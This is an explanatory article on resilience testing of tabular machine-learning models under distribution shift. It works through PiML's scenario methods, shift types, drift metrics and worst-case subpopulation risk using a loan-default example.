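# Resilience testing of tabular machine-learning models under distribution shift

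## What a resilience test measures

A resilience test measures how a machine-learning model's performance changes when the distribution of the data changes. The distribution is how often each combination of values occurs in the data. Nobody retrains or adjusts the model between measurements. Banks developed the test for models that score loan applicants, and it works the same way for hospital risk scores, insurance pricing and predictions of which customers will leave.

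All of these are tabular models, which predict an outcome from one row of a table. In a loan model, each row is an applicant, the columns (the features, written X) hold facts such as income and type of employment, and the outcome (written Y) is whether the applicant later defaulted. The developer fits the model on some of the rows and holds others back. The model's score on the held-out rows is the in-distribution baseline. Because those rows played no part in the fitting, the score shows whether the model learned a pattern that also holds for new applicants or only memorised the old ones.

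Suppose the held-out rows for a loan model are 80% salaried applicants and 20% self-employed applicants. The model is wrong for 10% of the salaried applicants and 25% of the self-employed ones, so its overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%. The lender then starts advertising through a firm that sells accounting software, and half of the applicants are now self-employed. The overall error rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%, although the error rate within each group hasn't changed.

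The 13% error rate is a correct average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of the held-out data, so it holds for any population with those shares and for few others. The 50/50 population is a scenario: a specific shifted dataset, or a reweighting of a dataset, on which an auditor scores the model. (An auditor here is anyone independent of the developer who must judge whether the model is fit for its use.) The degradation, or shift gap, is the model's baseline performance minus its performance on the scenario, in the same metric. Here, accuracy falls from 87% to 82.5%, a degradation of 4.5 percentage points.

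Lenders face this problem from the start, because they have repayment records only for the applicants they accepted. Newer kinds of model do not remove it. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies prior-fitted networks, which take the whole training table as a prompt and predict new rows in a single pass. These networks now outperform gradient-boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables. But their developers pretrain them on millions of synthetic datasets in which the prompt and the rows to predict come from the same source. When real data do not meet that condition, the predictions can get worse without any visible sign.

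### Where the name comes from

The term "resilience" comes from model validation in banking, a bank's independent review of its predictive models. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes the practice as it developed under the 2011 US supervisory guidance, which the agencies replaced in April 2026 (Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon, *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks*, 2026). Sudjianto and Zhang define resilience as a model's ability to stay accurate when the input distribution or external conditions change. They place it under outcome analysis, the part of a review that examines the model's outputs. Their fairly loose suggestions for testing it are to score the model on different time slices, on different customer segments and under simulated downturns.

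The more exact version is in PiML, an open-access Python toolbox for building and checking models. It launched in May 2022, and several financial institutions have adopted it. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists resilience among the toolbox's diagnostics and describes it as an evaluation of performance degradation under different out-of-distribution scenarios. It lists robustness as a separate diagnostic, though the two are easy to confuse.

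### Neighbouring tests

Robustness testing alters the rows themselves. PiML's *Robustness*, a chapter of the toolbox's user guide, describes a test that adds random noise to each numerical feature in proportion to that feature's spread, scores the model on the altered rows against the original outcomes, and repeats this ten times. An income of 40,000 might become 41,300, on the assumption that the applicant would still repay or default as before. The move from 80/20 to 50/50 changes no applicant's file, so a model could pass every noise test and still lose the 4.5 points.

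In adversarial testing, a person or program also edits rows, but searches for an edit that breaks the model, such as the smallest change to one application that turns a refusal into an approval (say, three more months in the current job). In a resilience test, no one is trying to break the model. The population changes because of events such as a recession or an advertising campaign, and the result is an average over many rows, most of them ordinary.

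Unlike a resilience test, which produces a figure for a model, out-of-distribution detection gives a verdict on each input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the usual aim as rejecting inputs that differ in meaning from anything in the training data. Whether detectors achieve this is disputed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot be expected to recognise an image of neither, and may label it with confidence. This dispute hardly matters for the loan model, because every applicant in the 50/50 population is of a familiar kind. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept them all, even though the model's error rises by a third.

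A resilience test runs before deployment on rows whose outcomes the auditor already has, whereas live drift monitoring runs afterwards on whatever data arrive. In lending, it can take a year or more to find out who defaulted, and until then a monitor has only the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that monitors which compare inputs also react to harmless changes. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small set of labelled rows. If the network can do both with little loss on the labelled rows, the batch probably lies away from the familiar data, and CALD raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts. Its mathematical guarantee of detection covers only very severe shifts, and the condition for that guarantee failed on all ten benchmarks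 where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it.

Farquhar and Gal argue in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, and they distinguish four meanings. Resilience testing usually uses the term in a broad sense. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a new dataset as out-of-distribution if its distribution of features differs from that of the training data, so a new mix of the same salaried and self-employed applicants qualifies. The scenarios in *Resilience*, the PiML user guide's chapter on the test, are all of this kind because each is a selection from the existing test rows. They stay inside the overlap, the region of inputs that occurs in both the original and the shifted population, so a good result on them is no evidence about kinds of applicants missing from the test set.

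### Three ways the data can change

A table of past loans is a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The first product multiplies the distribution of applicants' features, P(X), by the probability that an applicant with those features defaults, P(Y|X). The second multiplies the overall default rate, P(Y), by the distribution of features among people who default and among people who repay, P(X|Y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines the main kinds of shift by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

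Suppose the baseline data contain 200 self-employed applicants, of whom 80 (40%) default, and 800 salaried applicants, of whom 120 (15%) default. In total, 200 of the 1,000 applicants default.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the advertising campaign example, more self-employed people apply, but each group defaults at its old rate. The example also assumes that the new self-employed applicants resemble the old ones in every other feature. If they run younger businesses, the 25% error rate may change too. An auditor can imitate this shift without new data by giving each self-employed row a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each salaried row a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a tabular foundation model, uses a smoother version of this method that gives larger weights to rows near a randomly chosen point in the feature space. Because the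 weights depend only on the features, P(Y|X) stays the same wherever the reweighted data have rows. Weights that depend on the outcome, or on how badly the model predicted a row, can change P(Y|X).

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the mix of applicants stays at 80/20 but interest rates rise, and 20 self-employed applicants who would have repaid, as the model predicted, now default. Their files are unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions, but it is now wrong about 70 of the 200 self-employed applicants, up from 50. The error rate in that group rises from 25% to 35%, and the overall error rate rises from 13% to 15%.

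Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose defaults double from 200 to 400 in 1,000, but the distribution of features among defaulters and among payers doesn't change, so 40% of defaulters and 15% of payers are still self-employed. If the model misses 45% of defaulters and wrongly flags 5% of payers, its overall error at the old default rate is 13%. Those two rates are averages within each outcome, so they stay the same after the shift, but the overall error rises to 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 5% = 21%.

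Covariate shift can raise the default rate, so calling any rise in defaults a label shift is usually a mistake. The advertising campaign alone lifts the rate from 20% to 27.5% by bringing in more applicants from the riskier group. A true label shift changes P(X) and P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). With 400 defaults, the self-employed share of applicants rises to 25% and the default rate among them to 64%. When only the change in the outcome rate is at issue, "change in the outcome rate" is the safer term.

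Whether a change is better described as covariate shift or label shift depends partly on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the outcome, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") for problems in which the outcome determines the features. Their example of label shift is medical diagnosis, since a disease produces its symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing those symptoms. Loans fit covariate shift better, because an applicant's circumstances lead to the default. P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change at the same time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rarer than the others and, as of 2012, too hard to solve. But they were concerned with repairing a classifier, and an auditor who has the outcomes can measure the degradation whatever caused it.

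The terminology is inconsistent. Sudjianto and Zhang write "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected older definitions of covariate shift, including one in which P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. It helps to check which factor an author holds fixed before relying on the name.

### How far the data have moved

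Auditors also want to know how large a shift is, separately from the harm it does. The three common measures each compare the distribution of one feature in two samples.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of the feature into bins. If p is the share of the original sample in a bin and q the share of the new sample, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

with the sum running over all bins. For type of employment there are two bins. Salaried applicants go from 0.8 to 0.5 and contribute (−0.3) × ln(0.625) = 0.14, while self-employed applicants go from 0.2 to 0.5 and contribute 0.3 × ln(2.5) = 0.27. The PSI of the change is about 0.42. Both terms are positive, as they always are when a share moves, because q − p and ln(q/p) have the same sign. If a bin empties completely the index is infinite. For a numerical feature the result depends on where the bins begin and end: PiML's *Data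 Quality (Drift Test)* fixes their number at ten and lets the user choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of rows.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which of the two is the reference. The PSI is exactly the sum of the divergences in both directions, which statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence. In their passage on resilience, Sudjianto and Zhang mistakenly give the PSI as another name for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a separate quantity that compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives the correct identity. The error could cause real harm in practice, because a threshold meant for one measure would be useless for the other. For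 the move from 80/20 to 50/50, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.05, roughly an eighth of the PSI.

The other two measures need no bins. They work from the cumulative distribution, the share of rows at or below each value x, written F(x) for the original sample and G(x) for the new one. The KS distance (after Kolmogorov and Smirnov) is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the whole area between them:

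KS distance = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

For example, an income feature might have three levels, 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000, with shares of 20%, 50% and 30% in the original sample and 40%, 40% and 20% in the new one. The cumulative shares at the two lower levels rise from 20% and 70% to 40% and 80%. The KS distance is the larger of the two gaps, 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 6,000, in units of income. If the top level were 160,000, the KS distance would not change, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 16,000 because it depends on how far apart the values are. Credit analysts also use a KS score, which applies the same formula to the model's scores for defaulters and payers. A high KS score means the model separates the two groups well, whereas a high KS distance between samples means only that the feature's distribution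 has changed.

None of these measures uses the outcome or the model's predictions, so none of them can stand in for the degradation. The loan model shows how far apart the two can be:

| Population | Self-employed share | Default rate | Model error | PSI of employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 20% | 13% | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 0.42 |
| Concept shift | 20% | 22% | 15% | 0 |
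| Label shift | 25% | 40% | 21% | 0.01 |

The label shift adds the most error but barely changes the index. It might show up more strongly in other features, and an auditor would check all of them. Checking every feature would not help under the concept shift, because their distributions stay the same and the extra errors can be seen only in the repayment records.

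## Scenarios selected from the test set

The easiest way to build a scenario is to select rows the auditor already has. PiML ranks the test rows from worst to best, keeps the worst share α, and scores the model on those rows alone. In the toolbox's user guide, α is called the "worst-sample ratio" and runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At α = 0.2, the scenario contains 200 of the loan model's 1,000 test rows. At α = 1, it is the whole test set, and the score is the baseline. PiML has four methods, which differ in how they define "worst".

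### How PiML picks the rows

Worst-sample, the method PiML uses unless the user chooses another, sorts the test rows by absolute residual and keeps the rows with the largest values. A residual is the gap between the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment) and the model's predicted probability of default. If the model gave an applicant a 10% probability of default and the applicant defaulted, the residual is 0.9.

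Hard-sample selects test rows using two extra models, both built with XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees. PiML fits the first model, XGB-A, on the training data, then labels the 30% of test rows that XGB-A predicts worst as 1 and the rest as 0. It then fits a classifier, XGB-B, to predict this label from the features, and uses the predicted probability of label 1 as the row's difficulty. The scenario keeps the most difficult rows, and the model under test doesn't affect which rows are chosen.

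Outer-sample uses neither outcomes nor predictions. PiML takes the mean of each feature in the training data and measures how far each test row lies from that point:

d(x) = √ Σ (xⱼ − mⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is the row's value for feature j, mⱼ is the training mean of that feature, and the sum runs over all features. This is the Euclidean distance. The scenario keeps the most distant rows.

Worst-cluster uses K-means to sort rows into K groups. K-means places K centres, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. PiML runs K-means on the training features for each K from 2 to 10, scores the model on the test rows in each cluster, and keeps the cluster with the worst score. The auditor sets K instead of α, so the size of the scenario depends on which cluster scores worst.

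Every method except worst-cluster also lets the auditor name an immutable feature, whose distribution the scenario must leave unchanged. PiML splits that feature into bins with equal numbers of rows and keeps the worst share α of each bin, such as the worst 20% in each age group (the user guide's example). In the loan example, with one bin for each type of employment, the worst 20% would consist of 160 salaried and 40 self-employed applicants, still an 80/20 mix. The distribution can still change within a bin. If one bin covers ages 30 to 45, the rows that PiML keeps from it may all be close to 30. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) offer a more principled version. The user states which conditional distributions may shift (income given type of employment, for instance) while other parts of the data stay fixed, and the method estimates performance under the worst distribution that this allows.

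PiML also reports how the selected rows differ from the others. It computes each feature's PSI (or Wasserstein or KS distance), ranks the features by that value and shows the top ten. One passage of the user guide describes the comparison group as the entire test set, and another describes it as the remaining rows. The reference page for PiML's distance function specifies the remaining rows. The choice affects the PSI. Of the loan model's 130 errors, 80 are salaried applicants and 50 (38%) are self-employed. The PSI of employment type is 0.23 when these errors are compared with the other 870 rows and 0.17 when they are compared with all 1,000.

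### The Taiwan credit example

The user guide applies all four methods to a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, which, according to PiML, covers April to September 2005. The model, XGB2, predicts default using boosted trees of depth two.

On the hard samples, accuracy stays around 0.5 while α is below 0.4, which PiML's developers compare to a random classifier. It improves as α rises further. The outer-sample curve fluctuates with α, which they attribute partly to bad rows being hard to identify without using outcomes. In the worst-sample scenario at α = 0.3, Pay_1, the client's most recent repayment status, has the largest PSI, at about 0.55. The developers describe this as a significant change. When they make Pay_1 immutable, its PSI is much smaller. Pay_1 also shifts most in the worst-cluster scenario with ten clusters, where its Wasserstein distance is 0.12, which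 they consider a moderate change.

PiML now has a successor, MoDeVa, from the toolbox's co-creator Agus Sudjianto. Solytics Partners' *Unlock Speed, Scale, and Depth in AI/ML Analytics*, a vendor's product page, still lists resilience testing. MoDeVa's package page shows version 2.1.0, from July 2026, under a proprietary licence with a free developer tier. Neither page lists the four scenarios, so it is unclear whether MoDeVa keeps them. A bank switching toolkits should check before comparing new resilience figures with old ones.

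### Worst-sample accuracy depends only on the error rate

If the loan model predicts a default whenever the probability it estimates is above 0.5, every wrong prediction has a residual of at least 0.5 and every correct one has a residual of at most 0.5. The worst-sample ranking therefore puts all the errors first.

Let n be the number of test rows and e the overall error rate, so that the model is wrong about en rows. The scenario keeps αn rows. If α is no larger than e, every row in the scenario is an error and accuracy is zero. If α is larger, the scenario contains all en errors and αn − en correct predictions. Dividing the correct predictions by αn gives

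worst-sample accuracy = 1 − e/α for α > e, and 0 otherwise.

For the loan model, e is 13%:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-sample accuracy | 0% | 35% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Degradation (percentage points) | 87 | 52 | 30 | 13 | 0 |

Any other model with a 13% error rate has the same curve, even if it makes its mistakes about entirely different applicants. The fall from 87% to 35% follows arithmetically from the baseline, so an auditor who knows the baseline can draw the curve without running the test.

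Making a feature immutable has little effect on accuracy. If employment type is immutable, accuracy at α = 0.2 is 40% instead of 35%, because the model makes 50 errors on self-employed applicants and the scenario can include only 40 of them. From α = 0.25 upwards, the scenario can include all the errors, and accuracy is again 1 − e/α.

The formula also shows a mistake in the user guide, where PiML's developers write that performance "tends to decrease" as the worst-sample ratio increases. By their own definition, a higher ratio adds rows with smaller residuals, so accuracy rises or stays at zero. They correctly describe performance on the hard-sample curve as improving when the ratio increases. The error is probably in the wording and not in the software, but a reader who trusts the sentence will mistake the harshest end of the curve for the mildest.

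The identity is useful only for finding the lowest possible accuracy on a selection of a given size. A selection of αn rows can contain at most en errors, so its lowest possible accuracy is 1 − e/α. The loan model is therefore at least 74% accurate on any half of the test set an auditor picks.

Other metrics, such as the Brier score, can be more informative than accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared residual, so lower is better, and its worst-sample curve shows how large the worst misses are. Two models with the same error rate can have different curves if one of them is more confident when it is wrong. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random payer. When α is below e, AUC is no more informative than accuracy. Every defaulter in the scenario then has a predicted risk below 0.5 and every payer has one above it, so AUC is zero for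 any model, as long as the scenario contains both defaulters and payers.

### Selection on realised loss punishes chance

The worst-sample method ranks applicants by realised loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction turned out to be for each applicant. A large loss can come from a fault in the model or from bad luck, and the ranking does not show which.

Suppose default depends only on type of employment and on chance. Each self-employed applicant has a 40% probability of defaulting and each salaried applicant 15%, which matches the 80 and 120 defaults in the baseline data. No model could predict better from the same information than one that predicts exactly 40% and 15%. Both probabilities are below 50%, so this model classifies every applicant as someone who will repay, and it misclassifies the 200 who default.

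The worst 20% of the test set consists of those 200 defaulters, and the perfect model's accuracy falls from 80% to zero. Every salaried applicant in this scenario defaults, although the true rate is 15%, so the selection has created a concept shift.

The feature ranking can also mislead. If the selected rows contain an unusual share of defaulters, a feature that predicts default will usually differ between those rows and the rest. Of the 200 defaulters, 40% are self-employed, against 15% of the other 800 applicants, which gives employment type a PSI of 0.33. The model has the effect of employment type exactly right, but an auditor might conclude from this PSI that it handles employment type badly. Likewise, the PSI of 0.55 for Pay_1 is not evidence that XGB2 misuses repayment status.

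Selecting scenarios by realised loss can even favour a worse model. Suppose a competing model does not use employment type and predicts a 20% probability of default for everyone.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Perfect model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Each model's worst 20% | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Each model's worst 10% | 0.723 | 0.640 |

The perfect model scores worse than the other model on the worst 10% because all 100 of those rows are salaried applicants who defaulted. It correctly predicted a 15% probability of default for them, and they happened to default. The other model predicted 20%, so its residuals on these rows are smaller.

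### Hard-sample and memorised labels

Hard-sample could avoid this problem. XGB-B estimates difficulty from the features alone, so two applicants with identical files get the same difficulty, even if one defaults and the other repays. But few files in a real loan table are identical, and a large set of trees can memorise which rows had the label 1. This is a real risk with the steps in the PiML user guide, because XGB-B learns from the labelled test rows and then ranks those same rows, and the guide describes no split. If XGB-B memorises the labels, its ranking again reflects XGB-A's realised losses, including the part due to chance.

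This can change the measured accuracy substantially, even when the tested model and the test data stay the same. Suppose XGB-A makes the same predictions as the perfect model, and the table also contains columns that are unrelated to default but make each row unique. The worst 30% of rows for XGB-A, which are labelled 1, are the 200 defaulters and 100 of the self-employed applicants who repaid. If XGB-B learns only the general pattern, it ranks the self-employed as harder, because 90% of them are labelled 1, compared with 15% of salaried applicants. At α = 0.2 the scenario is then the self-employed group, and the perfect model's accuracy on it is 60%, which is its true accuracy for such applicants. If XGB-B instead memorises the labels, the scenario consists of 200 of the 300 rows labelled 1. About two-thirds of those rows are defaulters, so accuracy falls to about 33%.

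An auditor can prevent the memorising by dividing the test rows into five parts and ranking the rows in each part with a version of XGB-B trained on the other four. A row's own outcome then has no influence on its rank. Without this step, the accuracy of about 0.5 in the Taiwan example is hard to interpret. It could mean that XGB2 does little better than guessing for a recognisable kind of client, or that the scenario contains many clients selected because their outcomes were surprising. The comparison with a random classifier is appropriate only in the first case.

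### What counts as far from the mean

Outer-sample is the only one of the four methods that always produces a covariate shift, because it never uses the outcomes. Its weakness is the distance measure it relies on.

Euclidean distance depends on the units of each feature. If income is in dollars and age in years, an applicant who earns $2,000 more than average counts as far more unusual than one who is 50 years older than average. Rescaling helps, but the result depends on the method the auditor chooses. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives great weight to rare categories. If 1% of applicants have some attribute, recorded as 1 or 0, those applicants lie almost ten standard deviations from the mean on that feature. If each feature is instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one millionaire in the data can compress everyone else's incomes into a narrow range, so that income hardly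 affects the distance. The guide's account of outer-sample doesn't specify a scale, so the auditor has to find out which one the software used.

Correlated features distort Euclidean distance in two further ways. It counts the same difference several times when columns record nearly the same thing, such as a card balance in successive months. It also misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.9, and both are measured in standard deviations from the mean. An applicant at +1.5 on both is fairly ordinary, since people with high incomes tend to have high limits. An applicant with an income of +1 and a limit of −1 is very unusual. Their Euclidean distances are 2.1 and 1.4, so outer-sample ranks the ordinary applicant as more extreme. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlation, reverses the order, with values of 1.5 and 4.5.

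Even a good measure of distance from the average does not show how hard a case is to classify. An applicant who has missed every payment for six months is far from the average but easy to classify, while many borderline cases lie near it. This may explain the erratic outer-sample curve for the Taiwan data, although some of the movement at low α could be sampling noise. The curve suggests that XGB2's accuracy has no simple relationship with distance from the mean, and an auditor should report that even though this scenario did not produce a "worst" sample.

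### The worst of many clusters

K-means forms its clusters from the features alone, so each cluster is a group that an auditor could describe and a lender could encounter in practice. However, it uses Euclidean distance, so the clusters also depend on the scale of the features. Picking the worst cluster, as PiML does, creates a separate problem.

Suppose the loan model's true error rate is 13% for every kind of applicant, so that no group is weak. K-means divides the 1,000 test rows into ten clusters of 100. By chance, the measured error rate of a cluster varies around 13% with a standard deviation of

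√(0.13 × 0.87 / 100) = 3.4 percentage points.

The highest of ten such figures is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate. The worst cluster will therefore show an error rate of about 18%, which is 5 points above the true rate even though the model has no weakness there. That is more than the 4.5 points the model actually loses after the advertising campaign. With two clusters of 500 rows, the worse one will show an error rate of only about 14%. Performance on the worst cluster therefore tends to decline as K rises, even for a model with no weak spots. Real clusters also vary in size, and the smallest are more likely to come out worst because their error rates are the noisiest.

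A confidence interval computed from the worst cluster alone doesn't account for the auditor having picked it out of ten. The auditor can instead pick the worst cluster on one half of the test set and score the model on that cluster's rows in the other half. In the example above, the error rate in the second half would fall back to about 13% on average. A real weakness would remain in both halves, so a cluster consisting of the 200 self-employed applicants would have an error rate of about 25% in each.

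### Comparing two models

A bank often runs these tests to choose between a new model and the one it already uses. For a fair comparison, both models should face the same rows. The reference page for PiML's performance function specifies which methods allow this:

| Method | Uses outcomes | Uses the tested model | Same rows for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-sample | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard-sample | Yes | No | Yes |
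| Outer-sample | No | No | Yes |
| Worst-cluster | Yes | Yes | Only if both do worst on the same cluster |

An auditor can easily repair worst-cluster selection by keeping one set of clusters and scoring both models on all of them. Worst-sample selection has no similar fix. If two models each have a 13% error rate and never make the same mistake, then on the worst 13% of rows for either model, that model has 0% accuracy and the other has 100%.

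The hard-sample test puts models that resemble XGB-A at a disadvantage, even when every model is tested on the same rows, because XGB-A's mistakes determine which rows count as hard. Suppose α is 0.3 and XGB-B closely reproduces XGB-A's labels. A copy of XGB-A with a 13% error rate would have all 130 of its errors among the 300 hard rows, for an accuracy of 57%. A model with the same error rate, but whose mistakes were unrelated to XGB-A's, would score about 87% on those rows. In a comparison between boosted trees and a logistic regression, the trees would probably look less resilient than they are. XGB2 in the Taiwan example is also an XGBoost model, so some of its low accuracy on the hard samples may come from this resemblance.

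### Weak regions and forecasts

PiML's developers could reply that much of this criticism misses the purpose of the scenarios, which is to find where a model is weak. The user guide lists identifying areas for improvement as one aim of the test. Sudjianto and Zhang describe the search for weak segments as the first step in analysing a model's outputs. They recommend clustering to find groups that nobody has defined in advance, such as borrowers with thin credit histories and low credit scores. The validator then looks for the features and feature ranges associated with the errors. Depending on the cause, the developer might add an interaction between two features, simplify the model or build a separate model for the segment.

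This is a good defence of worst-cluster, and of hard-sample when XGB-B ranks only rows it was not trained on. Both can lead an auditor to a group with a recognisable description, and a second sample can confirm the weakness. Even an exaggerated drop does little harm if the auditor uses it only to decide where to look next. The defence is less convincing for worst-sample, because the model's largest errors need not form a region. PiML also has a more direct tool, WeakSpot, which Sudjianto and colleagues list as a separate diagnostic. It divides the data by one or two features at a time and finds the slices with large residuals. An auditor could also search for the worst subpopulation among groups defined by their features.

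The reply also fits poorly with the developers' description of the test as a check on how a model handles unexpected conditions. A reader who sees accuracy fall to 35% at α = 0.2 could easily take that as a forecast for a bad year, but a forecast needs a reason to expect a population with that composition. The advertising campaign gives a reason to expect the 50/50 mix, and a similar event could bring in more applicants from a weak cluster. A recession could make many expected payers default, but the auditor would have to estimate how many from economic data, since α is only a setting in the software. No campaign could attract just the applicants whose outcomes will surprise the model, because nobody knows those outcomes when they apply.

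## The worst subpopulation of a given size

PiML's worst-sample method selects the rows with the largest prediction errors, so its scenario includes rows with unlucky outcomes as well as rows with bad predictions. A stricter test also looks for the share α of the population on which the model does worst, but selects people only by their features. It could select the self-employed applicants, but not the applicants who defaulted against expectation, because nobody could have identified them when they applied.

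### Definition and formula

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the exact definition, which starts from μ(x), the model's average loss over everyone with features x, whatever their outcomes. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, μ(x) is an error rate. In the loan model, with employment type as the only feature, μ(x) is 25% for the self-employed and 10% for salaried applicants.

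A distribution of features Q counts as a subpopulation of size α or more if the original population P is a mixture of Q, with a weight of at least α, and some remainder. Put differently, no kind of applicant may be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P. The worst-case risk is the highest average of μ that any such Q can reach:

W(α) = max over Q of E_Q[μ(X)]

With many features there are far too many subpopulations to try one by one. An equivalent formula needs only a search over a single number, η:

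W(α) = min over η of { η + E[(μ(X) − η)₊] / α }

E is the average over the original population, and the subscript + turns negative values into zero. The variable η is a trial cut-off on the expected loss. For each cut-off, the formula takes the amount by which expected losses exceed η, averages it over the whole population, and divides by α as if all the excess fell on a share α of people.

Every cut-off η gives an upper limit on the risk. The average of μ in any subpopulation is at most η plus the average excess over η there. That excess averages at most 1/α times what it does in the original population, because no one's weight has grown by more than a factor of 1/α. The lowest limit is exact and occurs where a share α of the population lies above the cut-off, so W(α) is the average expected loss of those people. Banks use the same calculation for portfolio losses and call it conditional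 value-at-risk or expected shortfall.

For the loan model at α = 0.2, with a cut-off of η = 10%, the error for self-employed applicants is 15 points above the cut-off. They make up 20% of applicants, so the average excess over all applicants is 3 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15 points, so the worst-case error is 10% + 15% = 25%. At α = 0.5, dividing the same 3 points by 0.5 gives 6 points, so the worst-case error is 16%. The worst subpopulation at α = 0.5 contains all the self-employed and enough salaried applicants to make up half the population, so 40% of it is self-employed.

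| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the worst subpopulation | 25% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| Error of the worst sample | 100% | 65% | 43% | 26% | 13% |

The advertising campaign made self-employed applicants 2.5 times as common, a shift the definition allows when α is at most 1/2.5 = 0.4. The worst-case error at α = 0.4 is 17.5%, the same as the error the campaign produced. An auditor who had reported only the worst-case error at α = 0.5 would have given the lender a ceiling of 16%, which is lower than the error that occurred.

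Li and colleagues suggest setting α from the smallest group that the model has to serve well. They also let the auditor choose which features may define a subpopulation, and that choice can matter as much as α. Suppose half of each employment group applies through a broker. Among self-employed applicants, the error rate is 35% with a broker and 15% without. Among salaried applicants, it is 12% with a broker and 8% without. The group averages are still 25% and 10%, but including broker use as a feature raises the error rate of the worst half of the population from 16% to 17.2%. Adding features can raise W(α) but never lower it. Adding the outcome as well gives the worst-sample curve.

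### What averaging does to chance

The perfect model from the previous section, which predicts the true default probabilities of 40% and 15%, had an accuracy of zero on the 20% of rows with the largest losses. Selection by μ cannot separate the salaried applicants who defaulted from those who repaid, because they all have the same expected loss. The worst 20% by μ is the self-employed group, where the model's true accuracy is 60%.

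The averaging also ranks competing models correctly. On each model's worst 10% of rows, the perfect model had a worse Brier score than a model that predicts 20% for everyone (0.723 against 0.640). On the worst subpopulation of that size, the perfect model scores 0.240 and the other model 0.280. No model using the same features can beat the perfect model on this measure at any α, because the true probability gives the lowest expected Brier score for every kind of applicant. A model that is at least as good for every kind of applicant is also at least as good on its worst subpopulation.

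Although chance no longer affects who enters the subpopulation, it still affects how well any model can do there. The perfect model has a 40% error among the self-employed because their repayment is hard to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical models, notes that the best achievable performance differs between patient groups, which makes a well-motivated "worst case" hard to define. None of the training methods it compared, several designed to help the worst-off group, consistently beat ordinary training on the full dataset. A high W(α) therefore identifies a group for which the model is unreliable, but the developer may have no way to make it more reliable.

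### Estimating the worst case

In a real table few applicants have identical files, so the auditor sees each applicant's loss but not μ(x). Li and colleagues estimate μ with a second model that learns to predict the tested model's loss from the features. To avoid the memorisation that can spoil PiML's hard-sample method, they fit the second model on one part of the data and evaluate on another, rotating the parts so that every row is used once for evaluation.

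Splitting the data still leaves a bias because flexible models tend to pull extreme estimates towards the average. Suppose the second model estimates the expected error at 22% for the self-employed and 10.75% for salaried applicants. At α = 0.2 the formula returns 22%, which is 3 points too low. The correction adds the average gap between actual and predicted losses over the evaluation rows that the second model ranks in the worst share α. Those rows have an actual error rate of 25%, so the correction adds 3 points and raises the estimate to 25%.

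If the cut-off keeps exactly a share α of the evaluation rows, the corrected estimate is the average loss on those rows. The method is therefore easy to explain to a bank's risk committee: it predicts where the loan model will do badly, selects those applicants without looking at their outcomes, and counts the errors. If the second model ranks applicants badly, it will select the wrong ones, and the estimate will tend to be too low. If it has learned nothing, it selects at random and the estimate is 13%. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the loan model is equally good everywhere or that the second model failed to find where it does badly.

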